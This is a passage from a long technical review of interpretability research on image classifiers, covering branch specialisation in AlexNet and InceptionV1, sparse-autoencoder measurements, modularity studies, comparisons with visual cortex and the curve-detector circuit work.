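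The researchers compare two neighbouring blocks, mixed3a and mixed3b, to argue that filter size alone does not explain the specialisation. The blocks contain fairly similar features at the same scale, and both have a 5×5 branch. If only filter size mattered, mixed3a_5x5 should contain curves and mixed3b_5x5 should contain colour detectors, but neither does.

This is a good argument against the simplest form of the filter-size explanation, but the best size for a given kind of feature could change from one block to the next. The curves in mixed3b are built partly from smaller curves in mixed3a, so they may need a wider filter than those smaller curves do. A detector of colourless regions might also benefit from checking a wide area, because a small patch of a colourful photograph is often grey.

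The branches also differ in bottleneck width, with 16 channels in mixed3a_5x5 and 32 in mixed3b_5x5. A black-and-white detector needs little more than the total strength of colour around it, which a few channels can carry, while a set of curve detectors needs edges at many angles. The narrower bottleneck may therefore have carried enough information for colour but not for curves. No published count separates the effect of bottleneck width from that of filter size, since both vary together in InceptionV1.

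AlexNet gives a better answer to part of the objection. Its two branches have identical filters and identical widths, and they still divide colour from black-and-white. Separation alone can therefore produce at least one kind of specialisation. It doesn't follow that separation produced the curve branch in InceptionV1, where filter size may have decided which branch the curves went to, or even whether they gathered at all. To find out, one would train networks whose branches differ in only one respect. (The next section covers such training experiments and the proposed causes, including the effect of branching on gradients that *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) examines.)

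### Measuring the branch share of a learned feature

Counting units works only if each unit represents one feature. If features are directions spread over many units, the clearest units for a family of features could all be in one branch while other branches also represent part of those features. The same test can use directions from a sparse autoencoder, but each feature then has a share in every branch instead of a single location.

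Let dᵢ be the weight of unit i in the feature's direction. A natural measure is the share of the squared norm,

s = Σ dᵢ² over the branch / Σ dᵢ² over the whole layer.

The shares of the four branches then add up to 1. A different choice is the share of the norm, which is the square root of this number:

t = √s.

In a layer with four units, one in each branch, a feature that uses all four equally has the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). Each branch holds a quarter of the squared norm, so s is 0.25. The whole direction has a norm of 2 and its part in each branch has a norm of 1, so t is 0.5. The four values of t add up to 2, and a t of 0.5 is not evidence of specialisation.

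The difference is large for narrow branches. The 5×5 branch of mixed4d has 64 of the layer's 528 units. A direction that used all units equally would have

s = 64/528 ≈ 0.12 and t = √(64/528) ≈ 0.35.

A reported share of 0.4 is therefore either more than three times the chance level or only slightly above it.

| Branch | Units | Chance, squared norm | Chance, norm | Reported shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
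| mixed3b_5x5 | 96 of 480 | 0.20 | 0.45 | from nearly 0 to about 0.8, all features |
| mixed4c_5x5 | 64 of 512 | 0.13 | 0.35 | about 0.4, one animal feature |
| mixed4d_5x5 | 64 of 528 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.4 to 0.6, features for parts of animals |

These chance levels assume that weights are about the same size in every branch. If the 5×5 units had larger activations, most directions would have larger weights on those units, whatever the feature. The average share over all learned features in the layer would be a safer baseline.

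### Curve features spread beyond their branch

Gorton initially trained separate autoencoders on the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. This saved computation, and it seemed reasonable to assume that each feature would be in the branch with the smallest filter able to capture it. But an autoencoder trained only on the 5×5 units can't find features that also use units in other branches, so its results can't test that assumption.

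Gorton then trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b. The learned features were not distributed evenly among the branches. Some had almost nothing in the 5×5 branch, and the most concentrated one had about 80% there. The features concentrated in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, in agreement with the unit counts. However, no feature was entirely in the branch, and Gorton considers it likely that many features are spread across several. (A later section covers the new curve detectors from the autoencoders.)

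Gorton gives no formula for the 80% figure and excluded negative weights before computing the norm, which can overstate a branch's share. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 on a 5×5 unit and weights of 1 and -3 on two 3×3 units. The 5×5 branch holds 9/19, or 47%, of the full squared norm. Excluding the negative weight raises its share to 9/10, or 90%. If many features have large negative weights outside the branch, their published shares are too high.

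The most concentrated features are well above chance whichever norm Gorton used. A share of 0.8 is four times the chance level if it refers to the squared norm. If it refers to the norm itself, the squared share is 0.64, which is still more than three times the chance level. Features at 0.3 or 0.4 could be above or below chance, depending on the norm.

The counts of units and features can both be right. All 30 units that the catalogue lists as curve-related are in the 5×5 branch, but units in other branches can still be part of a curve feature without looking like curve detectors. For example, a polysemantic unit in the 3×3 branch might respond to a curve and several other things, and the catalogue would list it under something else or not at all. Gorton calls this cross-branch superposition and found it much more important than expected.

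The shares outside the branch could also come from units that are active alongside a feature but aren't used to detect it. An autoencoder learns directions that rebuild the activations, which favours including any unit that is usually active at the same time. For example, a line detector in the 3×3 branch responds to pieces of most curves, so the autoencoder may add it to the curve direction even if the next layer never uses it to recognise curves. Gorton's shares alone show where a feature's activity is, but not which part of it the network uses. Removing only the part of the direction outside the branch and measuring how later curve-related units respond would test this.

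Gorton also tried two later layers. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, the last block, a small fraction of the features were highly concentrated in the 5×5 branch and most were spread across the branches. The results for mixed4e were more like those for mixed3b. Gorton leaves what the concentrated features in these layers detect for later work, and suggests that people who looked only at units may have missed specialisation there because of superposition.

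### Animal features in the middle layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined the blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e. For each input, a k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising the features' total strength. Bozoukov set k to 32 and trained each autoencoder on a whole layer, with 16 times as many directions as units. One aim was to avoid dead features, which almost never activate and would make it harder to see how the useful ones are distributed.

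According to Bozoukov, the 5×5 branch of mixed4a contains features for complex geometric shapes, which fits the earlier description. From mixed4b onwards, the 5×5 branches mostly contain features for animals. In mixed4b, these features detect animals in a particular pose or position, such as facing left or standing on the right of the picture. Mixed4c has both these and more general animal features, and the next two blocks have features for particular species. In mixed4d, colour features make up a large share of the 1×1 branch.

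The most specific measurement is for mixed4d, where the 5×5 branch's share of the features for animal parts is between 0.4 and 0.6. If this is a share of the squared norm, it is 3.3 to 5 times the chance level of 0.12. If it is a share of the norm, the squared share is 0.16 to 0.36, or 1.3 to 3 times chance.

Bozoukov gives no formula, and the wording doesn't settle whether the shares use the plain norm or the squared norm. Bozoukov describes one mixed4c feature's share as "around 40% of its total norm", which taken literally means the plain norm. That would put the feature just above the chance level of 0.35, although Bozoukov counts it as specialised. But Bozoukov also treats shares of 0.4 to 0.6 in mixed4d as a sign that the 5×5 units represent most of the animal features. This fits the squared norm better, since on the plain norm even a share of 0.6 leaves 64% of the squared weight in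 other branches. Anyone with the code could check by measuring the shares of random directions in mixed4d, which would cluster around 0.12 for the squared norm or 0.35 for the plain norm.

How the features are selected also matters. An autoencoder with 16 times as many directions as mixed4d has units learns up to 8,448 features. If each feature used ten randomly chosen units equally, about 200 features would still have at least four of their ten units in the 5×5 branch, a squared share of 0.4 or more. Someone who searched for the most concentrated features would therefore find many even if the branches did not specialise. It would be more convincing to label the animal features first and then compare their shares with those of all other features.

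Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue, so it is unclear how common animal features are in the other branches. They are probably common throughout these layers, because many ImageNet classes are dogs. The training data may also contribute, since Bozoukov sampled the ten positions in each photograph with the largest activation vectors, which avoids most of the background and favours the animal. We would therefore expect many animal features in the 5×5 branch even without specialisation.

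Bozoukov also traced a path through three blocks by removing a feature's activity in one block and finding the feature most affected in the next. The path led from animals facing left and right in mixed4b to animals' faces in mixed4c, and then to white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. 5×5 units contributed the most to each of these features. This would be surprising if it held generally, because a 5×5 branch has no special connection to the previous block's 5×5 branch, but this is only one path. Showing that 5×5 features mainly feed other 5×5 features would require counting the strongest connections and comparing the share that link 5×5 features with the share expected from the branches' widths.

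From such examples, Bozoukov concludes that similar features appear in branches with the same filter size across different layers. If so, the filter-size explanation is more plausible. The reply in *Branch Specialization* relied on two neighbouring 5×5 branches that contained different features, whereas Bozoukov's 5×5 branches contain related features for four blocks in a row. Filter size would also explain colour features in a 1×1 branch, because detecting a colour doesn't require looking at neighbouring positions. But the black-and-white and colour detectors of mixed3a are in the 5×5 branch, so filter size can't be the whole explanation unless those detectors need the wider area for some other reason.

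## Finding out why branches specialise

The counts from AlexNet and InceptionV1 show that related units gather in one branch, but not why. One explanation is that the early and late layers of a branch adapt to each other during training, so a small initial difference between branches grows. Another is that each feature ends up in the branch whose architecture is best suited to computing it. Trained networks may also contain groups of related units even without branches, and a branched architecture may only make these groups visible.

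All of these could be true at once. Feedback could make the branches diverge, existing groups could determine which features stay together, and the architecture could determine which branch each group goes to.

### Feedback between early and late layers

*Branch Specialization* offers the feedback explanation as an intuition. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour-sensitive filters in its first layer, colour detectors form more easily in its second layer. Once those detectors exist, training strengthens the colour filters that feed them.

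A very simple network shows how strong this effect can be. Let branch k multiply its input by an early weight aₖ and then by a late weight bₖ, and let the network add up the outputs of two branches. If the input and the target are both 1, the error is e = 1 - a₁b₁ - a₂b₂, and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

rate of aₖ = e bₖ and rate of bₖ = e aₖ.

With two weights per branch, each weight grows in proportion to the other. If both weights start at 0.01 in the first branch and at 0.02 in the second, the two branches grow at the same percentage rate and end up supplying 20% and 80% of the output. With three weights per branch, each weight grows at e times the product of the other two, so the stronger branch grows at a higher percentage rate. From the same starting values, the weaker branch ends up supplying less than a hundred-thousandth of the output.

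Real branches have many units and ReLUs, so this shows only that feedback can turn a chance difference in the starting weights into an almost complete division. It also doesn't explain why related features gather in the same branch. If two features used separate weights, each would go to whichever branch started with an advantage for it, and they would end up together only half the time. Related features gather because they share components, as the curve-related units do.

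### One error for all branches

Brokman and Gilboa (2022) look at the gradients themselves in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*. Their branches are complete networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. The output is the sum f(x) = Σ vₖ(x), where vₖ(x) is the output of branch k. For a weight wₖ in that branch, the gradient of the loss L is

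∂L/∂wₖ = (∂vₖ/∂wₖ) × (dL/df).

If the network has several outputs, such as one score per class, the product is a dot product. Brokman and Gilboa call dL/df the collaborative part. It depends on the whole network's error and is the same for every branch. The distributive part, ∂vₖ/∂wₖ, depends only on the branch itself.

Suppose the target is 1 and the loss is ½(f - 1)², so that dL/df = f - 1. If the first branch outputs 0.9 and the second 0, the collaborative part is -0.1 for both. If the first branch then reaches 1 while the second still outputs 0, the collaborative part becomes 0 and the second branch learns nothing from this example. A branch also stops learning from an example if small changes to its weights don't affect its output on that example, because its distributive part is then 0.

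However, the error is also 0 if both branches output 0.5. The factorisation therefore allows specialisation but doesn't force it. To argue that specialised solutions are stable, Brokman and Gilboa turn to the second derivatives. With the squared loss, the entry for two weights in different branches is

(∂vₖ/∂wₖ) × (∂vₗ/∂wₗ),

which is 0 whenever either branch is insensitive to the example. Changing one branch then doesn't disturb the training of the other. They conjecture that branched networks usually settle in such states, on the assumption that a trained network fits few examples exactly. This fits poorly with the simple account above, in which a perfect fit by one branch is what stops the other from learning.

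They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 branches of about 80,000 parameters each. After training, some branches contributed strongly to particular classes, while others produced almost no output for any image. Some branches also responded to different kinds of images within the same class. For horses, deer and birds, the images that most strongly activated the correct class in one branch were mainly close-ups of heads, while those in another showed mainly whole bodies.

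One would expect some branches to stay silent if the first branches to learn a task remove the error that would train the rest. In a toy problem with four data points, Brokman and Gilboa found that adding branches hardly changed the number of active ones, counting a branch as active if the size of its response was at least 10% of the largest. But in the CIFAR-10 networks, they limited the summed class scores to between -1 and 1. If they cut off scores outside that range, the gradient would vanish at the limits, which could leave some branches untrained for a different reason.

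When the outputs of complete networks are added together, one network can also output almost nothing without hurting the result much. This may be less likely in InceptionV1, where the next block can use each branch's units separately. The experiment also doesn't isolate feedback between early and late layers. One could test the role of that feedback by freezing the first layer of each branch at its random starting weights and measuring how much specialisation remains.

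### Matching the branch to the task

A 2021 workshop paper, *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, tests the role of architecture directly. The researchers trained two-branch networks on artificial images of Gabor patterns, 32 pixels wide. Each network had to output the pattern's angle and the average pixel value, which the researchers called colour. One branch was convolutional and the other was fully connected, so each of its first-layer units had a separate weight for every pixel. The researchers expected the convolutional branch to suit the angle task, which probably requires edge detection, and the fully connected branch to suit the averaging task.

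After training, they lesioned one branch at a time. The mean squared error for the angle was 0.0074 both in the intact network and with the convolutional branch alone. With the fully connected branch alone it was 0.3367, the same as with neither branch. The average-value task depended only on the fully connected branch. The tasks divided this way in all ten training runs, and changing the weight of each task in the loss did not alter the division. The convolutional branch had three times as many parameters as the fully connected branch, but it did not come to perform both tasks.

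The researchers then gave the network two identical convolutional branches and replaced the average with the size of the pattern. The table shows the angle errors, where "main" means the branch that matters more for the angle.

| Branches and training | Intact | Other branch removed | Main branch removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, both tasks at once | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
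| Identical branches, both tasks at once | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Identical branches, new task every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
| Identical branches, new task every ten epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

Identical branches also divided the work, so specialisation doesn't require a difference in architecture. The division was less complete and varied considerably between the five runs, and both branches sometimes contributed to the angle task.

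Alternating the tasks every ten epochs weakened the division further. The paper suggests this as a possible model for brain regions that take part in many tasks. Both alternating conditions also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a penalty on changing weights that mattered for the other task. These additions can't explain the difference between the two conditions, but they make it harder to compare either one with joint training.

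A bigger problem is that the intact networks trained with ten-epoch blocks had an angle error almost 13 times as large. How much they had learned depends on how the angles were scaled. With both branches removed, the error is about 1/3, which is what a network that always outputs 0 would get if the angles ran evenly from 0 to 1. On that scale, always guessing the middle angle gives an error of 1/12, or 0.083, so the ten-epoch networks would hardly have learned the angle task. If the angles ran evenly from -1 to 1, always guessing the middle angle would give 1/3, and the networks would have learned a good deal. The weaker division is therefore only tentative evidence about specialisation in networks that perform well.

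Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, found a similar division with natural images. The convolutional network started from random weights and had parallel streams through all its convolutional layers. In most trained copies, colour separated from shape, as in AlexNet. Removing the colour stream made the network worse at recognising animate things, while removing the shape stream made it worse at recognising both animate and inanimate things.

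These results make it more plausible that filter size determines which branch of InceptionV1 a group of features ends up in, as Bozoukov's animal features also suggested. That would help explain why the same kinds of feature keep appearing in the same branch, which feedback from random starting weights can't explain by itself.

### Identical pathways trained on video

The training task affects whether two identical branches diverge. In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) asked whether one network could reproduce the two main pathways of the mammalian visual cortex. The ventral pathway supports object recognition, and the dorsal pathway supports motion perception and the guidance of movement.

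One residual network for video splits after its first layer into two identical pathways of ten blocks each, and joins their outputs at the end. It was trained without labels using contrastive predictive coding, in which the network predicts its own later representation of a video from earlier frames and has to distinguish the correct representation from alternatives.

To compare the network with mouse cortex, they used recordings of neurons in five visual areas while mice watched natural films. For each brain area and each network layer, they measured how similar the responses to each pair of short film segments were, then compared the resulting tables of similarities. Two systems score highly if the same pairs of segments produce similar responses in both. This method avoids having to match individual units with individual neurons.

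A network with a single pathway matched the ventral areas much better than the dorsal ones. In the split network, one pathway resembled the ventral areas, and the other matched the most dorsal area much better than the single-pathway network did. Splitting the network did not raise the best score for the other dorsal area. The ventral-like pathway was better at classifying objects, and the dorsal-like one was better at judging which way a field of dots was moving. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway still gave the right direction almost 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

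Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that predicting video requires two conflicting kinds of representation. A unit that represents an object's shape should respond the same way however the object moves, while a unit that represents motion should respond the same way whatever the object's shape. In a single pathway, the two kinds of representation compete for the same units, and shape representations dominate. Separate pathways reduce this competition.

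When Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same two-pathway network to name the action in each video, both pathways became ventral-like. Separate, identical branches are therefore not enough to produce a division into ventral-like and dorsal-like pathways. Feedback within each branch is not enough either, since both kinds of training allowed it. But they tried only one predictive method and two supervised tasks, so other forms of supervision might also produce the division. The division between ventral and dorsal areas is also less clear in mice than in primates.

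### Groups of connections in unbranched layers

If branches only make existing groups visible, similar groups should appear in the weights of an ordinary layer. The researchers behind *Branch Specialization* looked for them between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They took the absolute values of the weights, so that excitation and inhibition count equally, and applied singular value decomposition,

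|W| = Σ σᵣ uᵣ vᵣᵀ.

Each term is a pattern of connections whose strength is the singular value σᵣ. The vector uᵣ has one entry per first-layer unit, and vᵣ has one per second-layer unit. Units with similar entries tend to have similar connections. This factorisation is used to look for structure across a whole layer, whereas the earlier one was used to read a single unit.

The researchers report that the leading vector separated colour units from black-and-white ones and that the next seemed to represent frequency. They found the same order in a copy trained on photographs of places. Colour and black-and-white units in the first layer therefore tend to connect to different units in the second.

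Whether the leading vector can show such groups depends on a detail of the calculation. Suppose two colour units and two black-and-white units connect to two units of each kind in the next layer:

| From / to | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Black-and-white 1 | Black-and-white 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Black-and-white 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Black-and-white 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

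Multiplying this table by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (10, 10, 10, 10), so one singular value is 10. Multiplying it by (1, 1, -1, -1) gives (6, 6, -6, -6), so the next is 6. The others are 0. The leading vector has the same sign everywhere and shows only that all the units are connected. The split between colour and black-and-white appears in the second vector.

This happens with any table of positive numbers, because the entries of its leading vector share one sign. Subtracting the average, 2.5, leaves 1.5 within each pair of groups and -1.5 between them. The split then comes first, still with a singular value of 6. *Branch Specialization* calls the experiment "weight PCA" in its credits, and principal component analysis normally subtracts averages, so the researchers may well have done so here.

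Without centring, the leading vector could separate the units merely because some have stronger connections overall. Suppose every connection from a colour unit is 4 and every connection from a black-and-white unit is 1. The leading vector for the first layer is then proportional to (4, 4, 1, 1), which separates the two kinds of unit even though each unit connects equally strongly to every unit in the next layer. Centring each row and each column removes these differences in overall strength and leaves only the pattern of which units connect to which.

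The decomposition also led to a prediction. If frequency is the next most important difference after colour, more branches should divide by frequency too. The researchers trained a small network with its first layer split into four branches, and these came out as

- high-frequency black-and-white,
- medium-frequency, mostly black-and-white,
- medium-frequency colour,
- low-frequency colour.

This is good evidence that the groups determine how the branches divide, because the researchers worked out what to expect from unbranched networks. However, they judged the branches by eye in a single small model. A blind count over several training runs would make the result much stronger.

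### Measuring modularity across a network

A decomposition finds leading patterns in any table of weights, even a random one, so one also needs to know whether the groups are clearer than chance would produce. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested this by treating a network as a graph. Each unit is a point, and the link between two units in neighbouring layers is the total absolute weight between them. For a division into groups X₁, X₂ and so on, the normalised cut is

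Σ (total weight of the links that leave Xᵢ) / (total weight of all links at the units in Xᵢ),

where a link inside a group counts twice in the lower sum, once for each end. In the 4×4 example, put all the colour units from both layers in one group and all the black-and-white units in the other. The links that leave each group add up to 8, and the lower sum is 40, so the normalised cut is 8/40 + 8/40 = 0.4. If all the weights were 2.5, the same division would give 20/40 + 20/40 = 1. Lower values mean more separate groups.

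To see how much of this could occur by chance, Filan and colleagues randomly rearranged the weights within each layer and searched for the best groups again. All six ImageNet networks they tested, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, had a lower cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 mostly did no better than their shuffled versions, unless the researchers trained them with dropout and then removed most of their weights.

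An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), had even more mixed results for CIFAR-10. One of ten networks had clearer groups than all 320 of its shuffled versions, but five had less clear groups than all of theirs. The researchers called the trained networks "still rather monolithic". Groups in unbranched networks are therefore real but often weak, and depend on how the network is trained.

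Groups defined by weights might also have no distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed such groups and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer. By their average measure, removing groups found from the weights in VGG-16 caused a loss about 50% larger than removing random groups. In ResNet-18, the average group was slightly less important than a random one, although more groups than expected were unusually important.

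Hod and colleagues also synthesised one image for each group to activate all its units together. In the larger networks, these images usually activated the groups more strongly than equivalent images activated random groups, which suggests that the units in a group respond to related visual features. However, lesioning a group rarely affected some classes much more than others, and in VGG-16 the effects were more even across classes than those of lesioning random groups. This is consistent with the AlexNet and InceptionV1 branches, which contain visual features such as colours and curves rather than everything needed to recognise one class.

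In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber start with a particular function and train masks over a network's weights to find which weights it depends on. They therefore know what that group of weights does without the separate test that clustering requires.

### Tasks that divide an ordinary network

Groups should be clearest when a network has to do two tasks that need little information from each other. Filan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small pictures, such as handwritten digits, placed side by side. In one version, both halves belonged to the same class, and the network had to name it. In the other, the halves were independent, and the network had to add their class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. A network can process the independent halves separately before combining them. Measured relative to shuffled copies of each network,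 the groups were clearer in networks trained on independent halves than in those trained on matching halves.

Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, made a similar comparison with AlexNet. They placed short text labels on photographs and trained one copy of the network to recognise both the object and the text. They trained another copy on the same images to name the object at two levels of detail, such as a broad category and a specific kind. The copy with related tasks shared its units more evenly between them than the copy with unrelated tasks, where fewer units contributed to both, especially in later layers. Even the first layer shared less than the researchers had expected, perhaps because reading text mainly requires detecting horizontal and vertical lines.

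In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied a VGG-16 network trained on both faces and objects. Nothing in the architecture separated the two tasks. The network had a single output layer for 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object, according to *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, which reuses it. Dobs and colleagues removed the filters in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal harmed face and object recognition. They found that the network had largely separated the two tasks, with general processing in early layers and more specialised units later.

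Choosing filters for their importance to faces is likely to produce some difference between the tasks, so comparisons with other categories are important. In a talk abstract, Dobs reports that networks trained on objects together with food or cars showed less separation, so the ranking method probably doesn't create the whole effect. The result also suggests that some pairs of tasks divide a network more readily than others, which agrees with the experiments on text and paired pictures.

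Units can also specialise without being trained on separate tasks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph. They found sets of units that responded mainly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They lesioned each set and measured the change in accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The changes were almost uncorrelated between sets, with an average correlation of 0.02.

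In one late layer, 36% of the units in the trained network were selective for one of these categories, compared with 15% in an untrained copy. The untrained units' preferences were also weaker and did not carry over to a second set of images. These results from Prince and colleagues are good evidence that learning to tell photographs apart is enough to produce groups with different roles. However, the groups share a layer and its inputs, so the results do not show that they would form in separate branches if the network had them.

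### Comparisons with the visual cortex

The colour split in AlexNet also resembles a division in the brain. In V2, an area of the primate visual cortex, some stripes of tissue contain neurons sensitive to orientation or brightness, and others contain neurons selective for colour. *Branch Specialization* mentions this parallel but does not claim that it is more than an analogy. In a comment on the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes write that many of their colleagues would expect each cortical area to need its own developmental mechanism to specialise. Networks whose branches specialise without such mechanisms show that general learning rules can be enough in principle.

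They don't show that the brain develops this way. Researchers still disagree about whether face recognition uses mechanisms of its own, as *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* explains. The brain also has physical constraints that most artificial networks lack, such as the resources that long connections require.

*Topographic DCNNs trained on a single self-supervised task capture the functional organization* tests whether such a constraint could produce separate pathways. The researchers trained a network on one task without labels and encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as a stand-in for keeping connections short. The network developed separate streams that matched those in human brain scans. The match was closer than with supervised training but depended on giving the constraint the right weight.

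A branch is an extreme form of the same constraint, because it removes all connections to units outside it. *Branch Specialization* similarly suggests that, in a network cut into pieces that can exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features together because they probably need to share more information. Training networks with gradually weaker connections between two halves could test this by showing whether colour and black-and-white units begin to separate before the connections are completely gone.

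## From single units to circuits

Groups of strongly connected units show where a network's computations may lie, but not what the units compute. Finding that out requires labelling the units at both ends of a connection and reading the weights between them, as the researchers did for the high-low frequency detectors. A circuit consists of features and the weights that connect them. A drawing of a circuit represents a hypothesis about how the network computes something, such as that a unit detects cars by combining windows and wheels. Researchers can test the hypothesis by changing the weights.

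### Three speculative claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic elements of a network. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The researchers call this universality.

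In practice the directions are often single units, but the definition of a circuit covers combinations too. If W holds the weights between two layers, the weight from direction u in one layer to direction v in the next is

uᵀWv = Σ uᵢWᵢⱼvⱼ.

Suppose two edge units connect to a line unit with weights of 2 and 1. The direction that adds the two edge units then connects to it with a weight of 3. In a convolution, the same calculation applies at each relative position.

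Olah and Cammarata's group called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims became part of modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Distill, the online journal that published this article and later ones on InceptionV1's circuits, also described the series as early-stage exploratory research.

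Claims about a particular circuit are easy to refute, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The general claim about features is much harder to refute, because a unit that makes no sense might always be part of a direction that nobody has found yet.

Universality matters mostly for how to organise the research. If it holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for many networks. Otherwise, they would have to study each network separately, and only a few important ones would be worth the effort.

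### Testing ten curve detectors

The most thorough case study so far is in *Curve Detectors*, where Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran a series of tests on a family of ten units in mixed3b. They chose curves because curves fall between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and ears or cars, which many researchers doubted networks detect. Artificial curves are also easy to draw. The units respond best to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation.

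The researchers wanted to show that curves themselves activate the units, that many kinds of curve do so, that nothing unrelated does, and that the family of units covers all orientations. Their main evidence for the first claim comes from synthesised images. Every run of the search for images that activate the units produced curves, even with a diversity term.

The tests on photographs concentrated on unit 379. Its value before the ReLU averages about -200 and is positive in only 11% of cases, so the unit is usually far from active. Activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. In random samples from different activation levels, the strongest activations came from clear curves and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees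 away from the preferred orientation.

Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He took a fixed number from each interval of 100 on the activation scale and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of an opposing orientation. The labels separated well by activation, and the images that activated the unit strongly almost always showed curves. But strong activations are rare. Most images that activate the unit do so only weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of them.

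Frequent weak activations can contribute more to a unit's average output than rare strong ones, so the researchers also measured each level's contribution by multiplying the activation by its probability. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's average output.

That leaves 45% for images labelled as unrelated or opposing. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues suspect labelling errors and noisy images. To look for curves the labelling had missed, they multiplied the activation of each mixed3a unit by its weight to unit 379, took absolute values, and synthesised an image for the resulting combination. Many of these images showed faint curves where Cammarata had seen none. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages of them, which made subtle curves hard to judge.

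The synthesised images are weaker evidence than they look, because they show what the active mixed3a units normally detect. If a small curve detector in mixed3a responded to something else in the photograph, the synthesised image would still contain a curve. The 55% figure therefore supports the claim that the unit mainly detects curves, but not that it detects only curves. A second person's labels would be a more independent check.

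### Orientation, radius and corners

Rotating a photograph that activates one curve detector lowers that unit's activation and raises its neighbour's. Each unit's response, plotted against the angle, is roughly a bell-shaped curve, and the units peak one after another as the photograph turns through a full circle. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same feature.

By drawing curves, the researchers could vary orientation and radius separately. Some simple drawings activated a unit 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. This unit's activations have a long tail, so such high values are less rare than in a bell-shaped distribution, where they would be practically impossible. If 89% of its outputs are zero and the rest follow an exponential curve exactly, about one position in 570,000 would reach that level, or one position in roughly every 700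 photographs. The drawings are therefore about as effective as the best natural examples.

Tight curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, because a tighter curve turns further over the same length and is more likely to include a piece at the orientation the unit prefers. An arc of length s and radius r turns through s/r radians, so a 60-pixel arc turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels and 115 degrees if its radius is 30. A straight line, which can be treated as a curve of infinite radius, produced only weak activations in a narrow range of orientations.

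The researchers also drew angles. An angle activated a unit when one of its sides lined up with part of the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Activation increased as they rounded off the corner. Filling in the shapes or changing their colour had little effect.

However, tiny changes in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes changed the units' activation by several standard deviations. Two drawings that look the same to a person can produce very different responses, so "detects curves" describes the units' general behaviour better than their response to any one image. The units also respond slightly to short lines that stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. Nobody knows why, but this response may help the network recognise clock faces and wheels, or fur, or it may be a by-product of how the network builds curve detectors.

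InceptionV1 also has curve detectors in the layers before and after mixed3b. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves in the opposite orientation, while those in mixed3b do not. In mixed4a, unit 406 appears to detect upward-facing curves but has a confusing response at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explains the confusing response. The researchers think that from this layer on, units are better described by objects than by abstract shapes.

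### Building curves from lines

The tests above measure only how a curve detector's output depends on its input. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) follows the weights back towards the pixels. Gabor filters feed early line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small curve detectors, and these feed the curve detectors in mixed3b.

The strongest connections are easy to interpret. The expanded weights from a small curve detector in mixed3a to a large one of the same orientation in mixed3b form a 5×5 grid, in which the positive weights trace the curve. The small detector excites the large one wherever it finds a piece of curve that runs along the large curve. Small detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

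For a different orientation, the same pattern of weights appears again, rotated. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a matching way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x).

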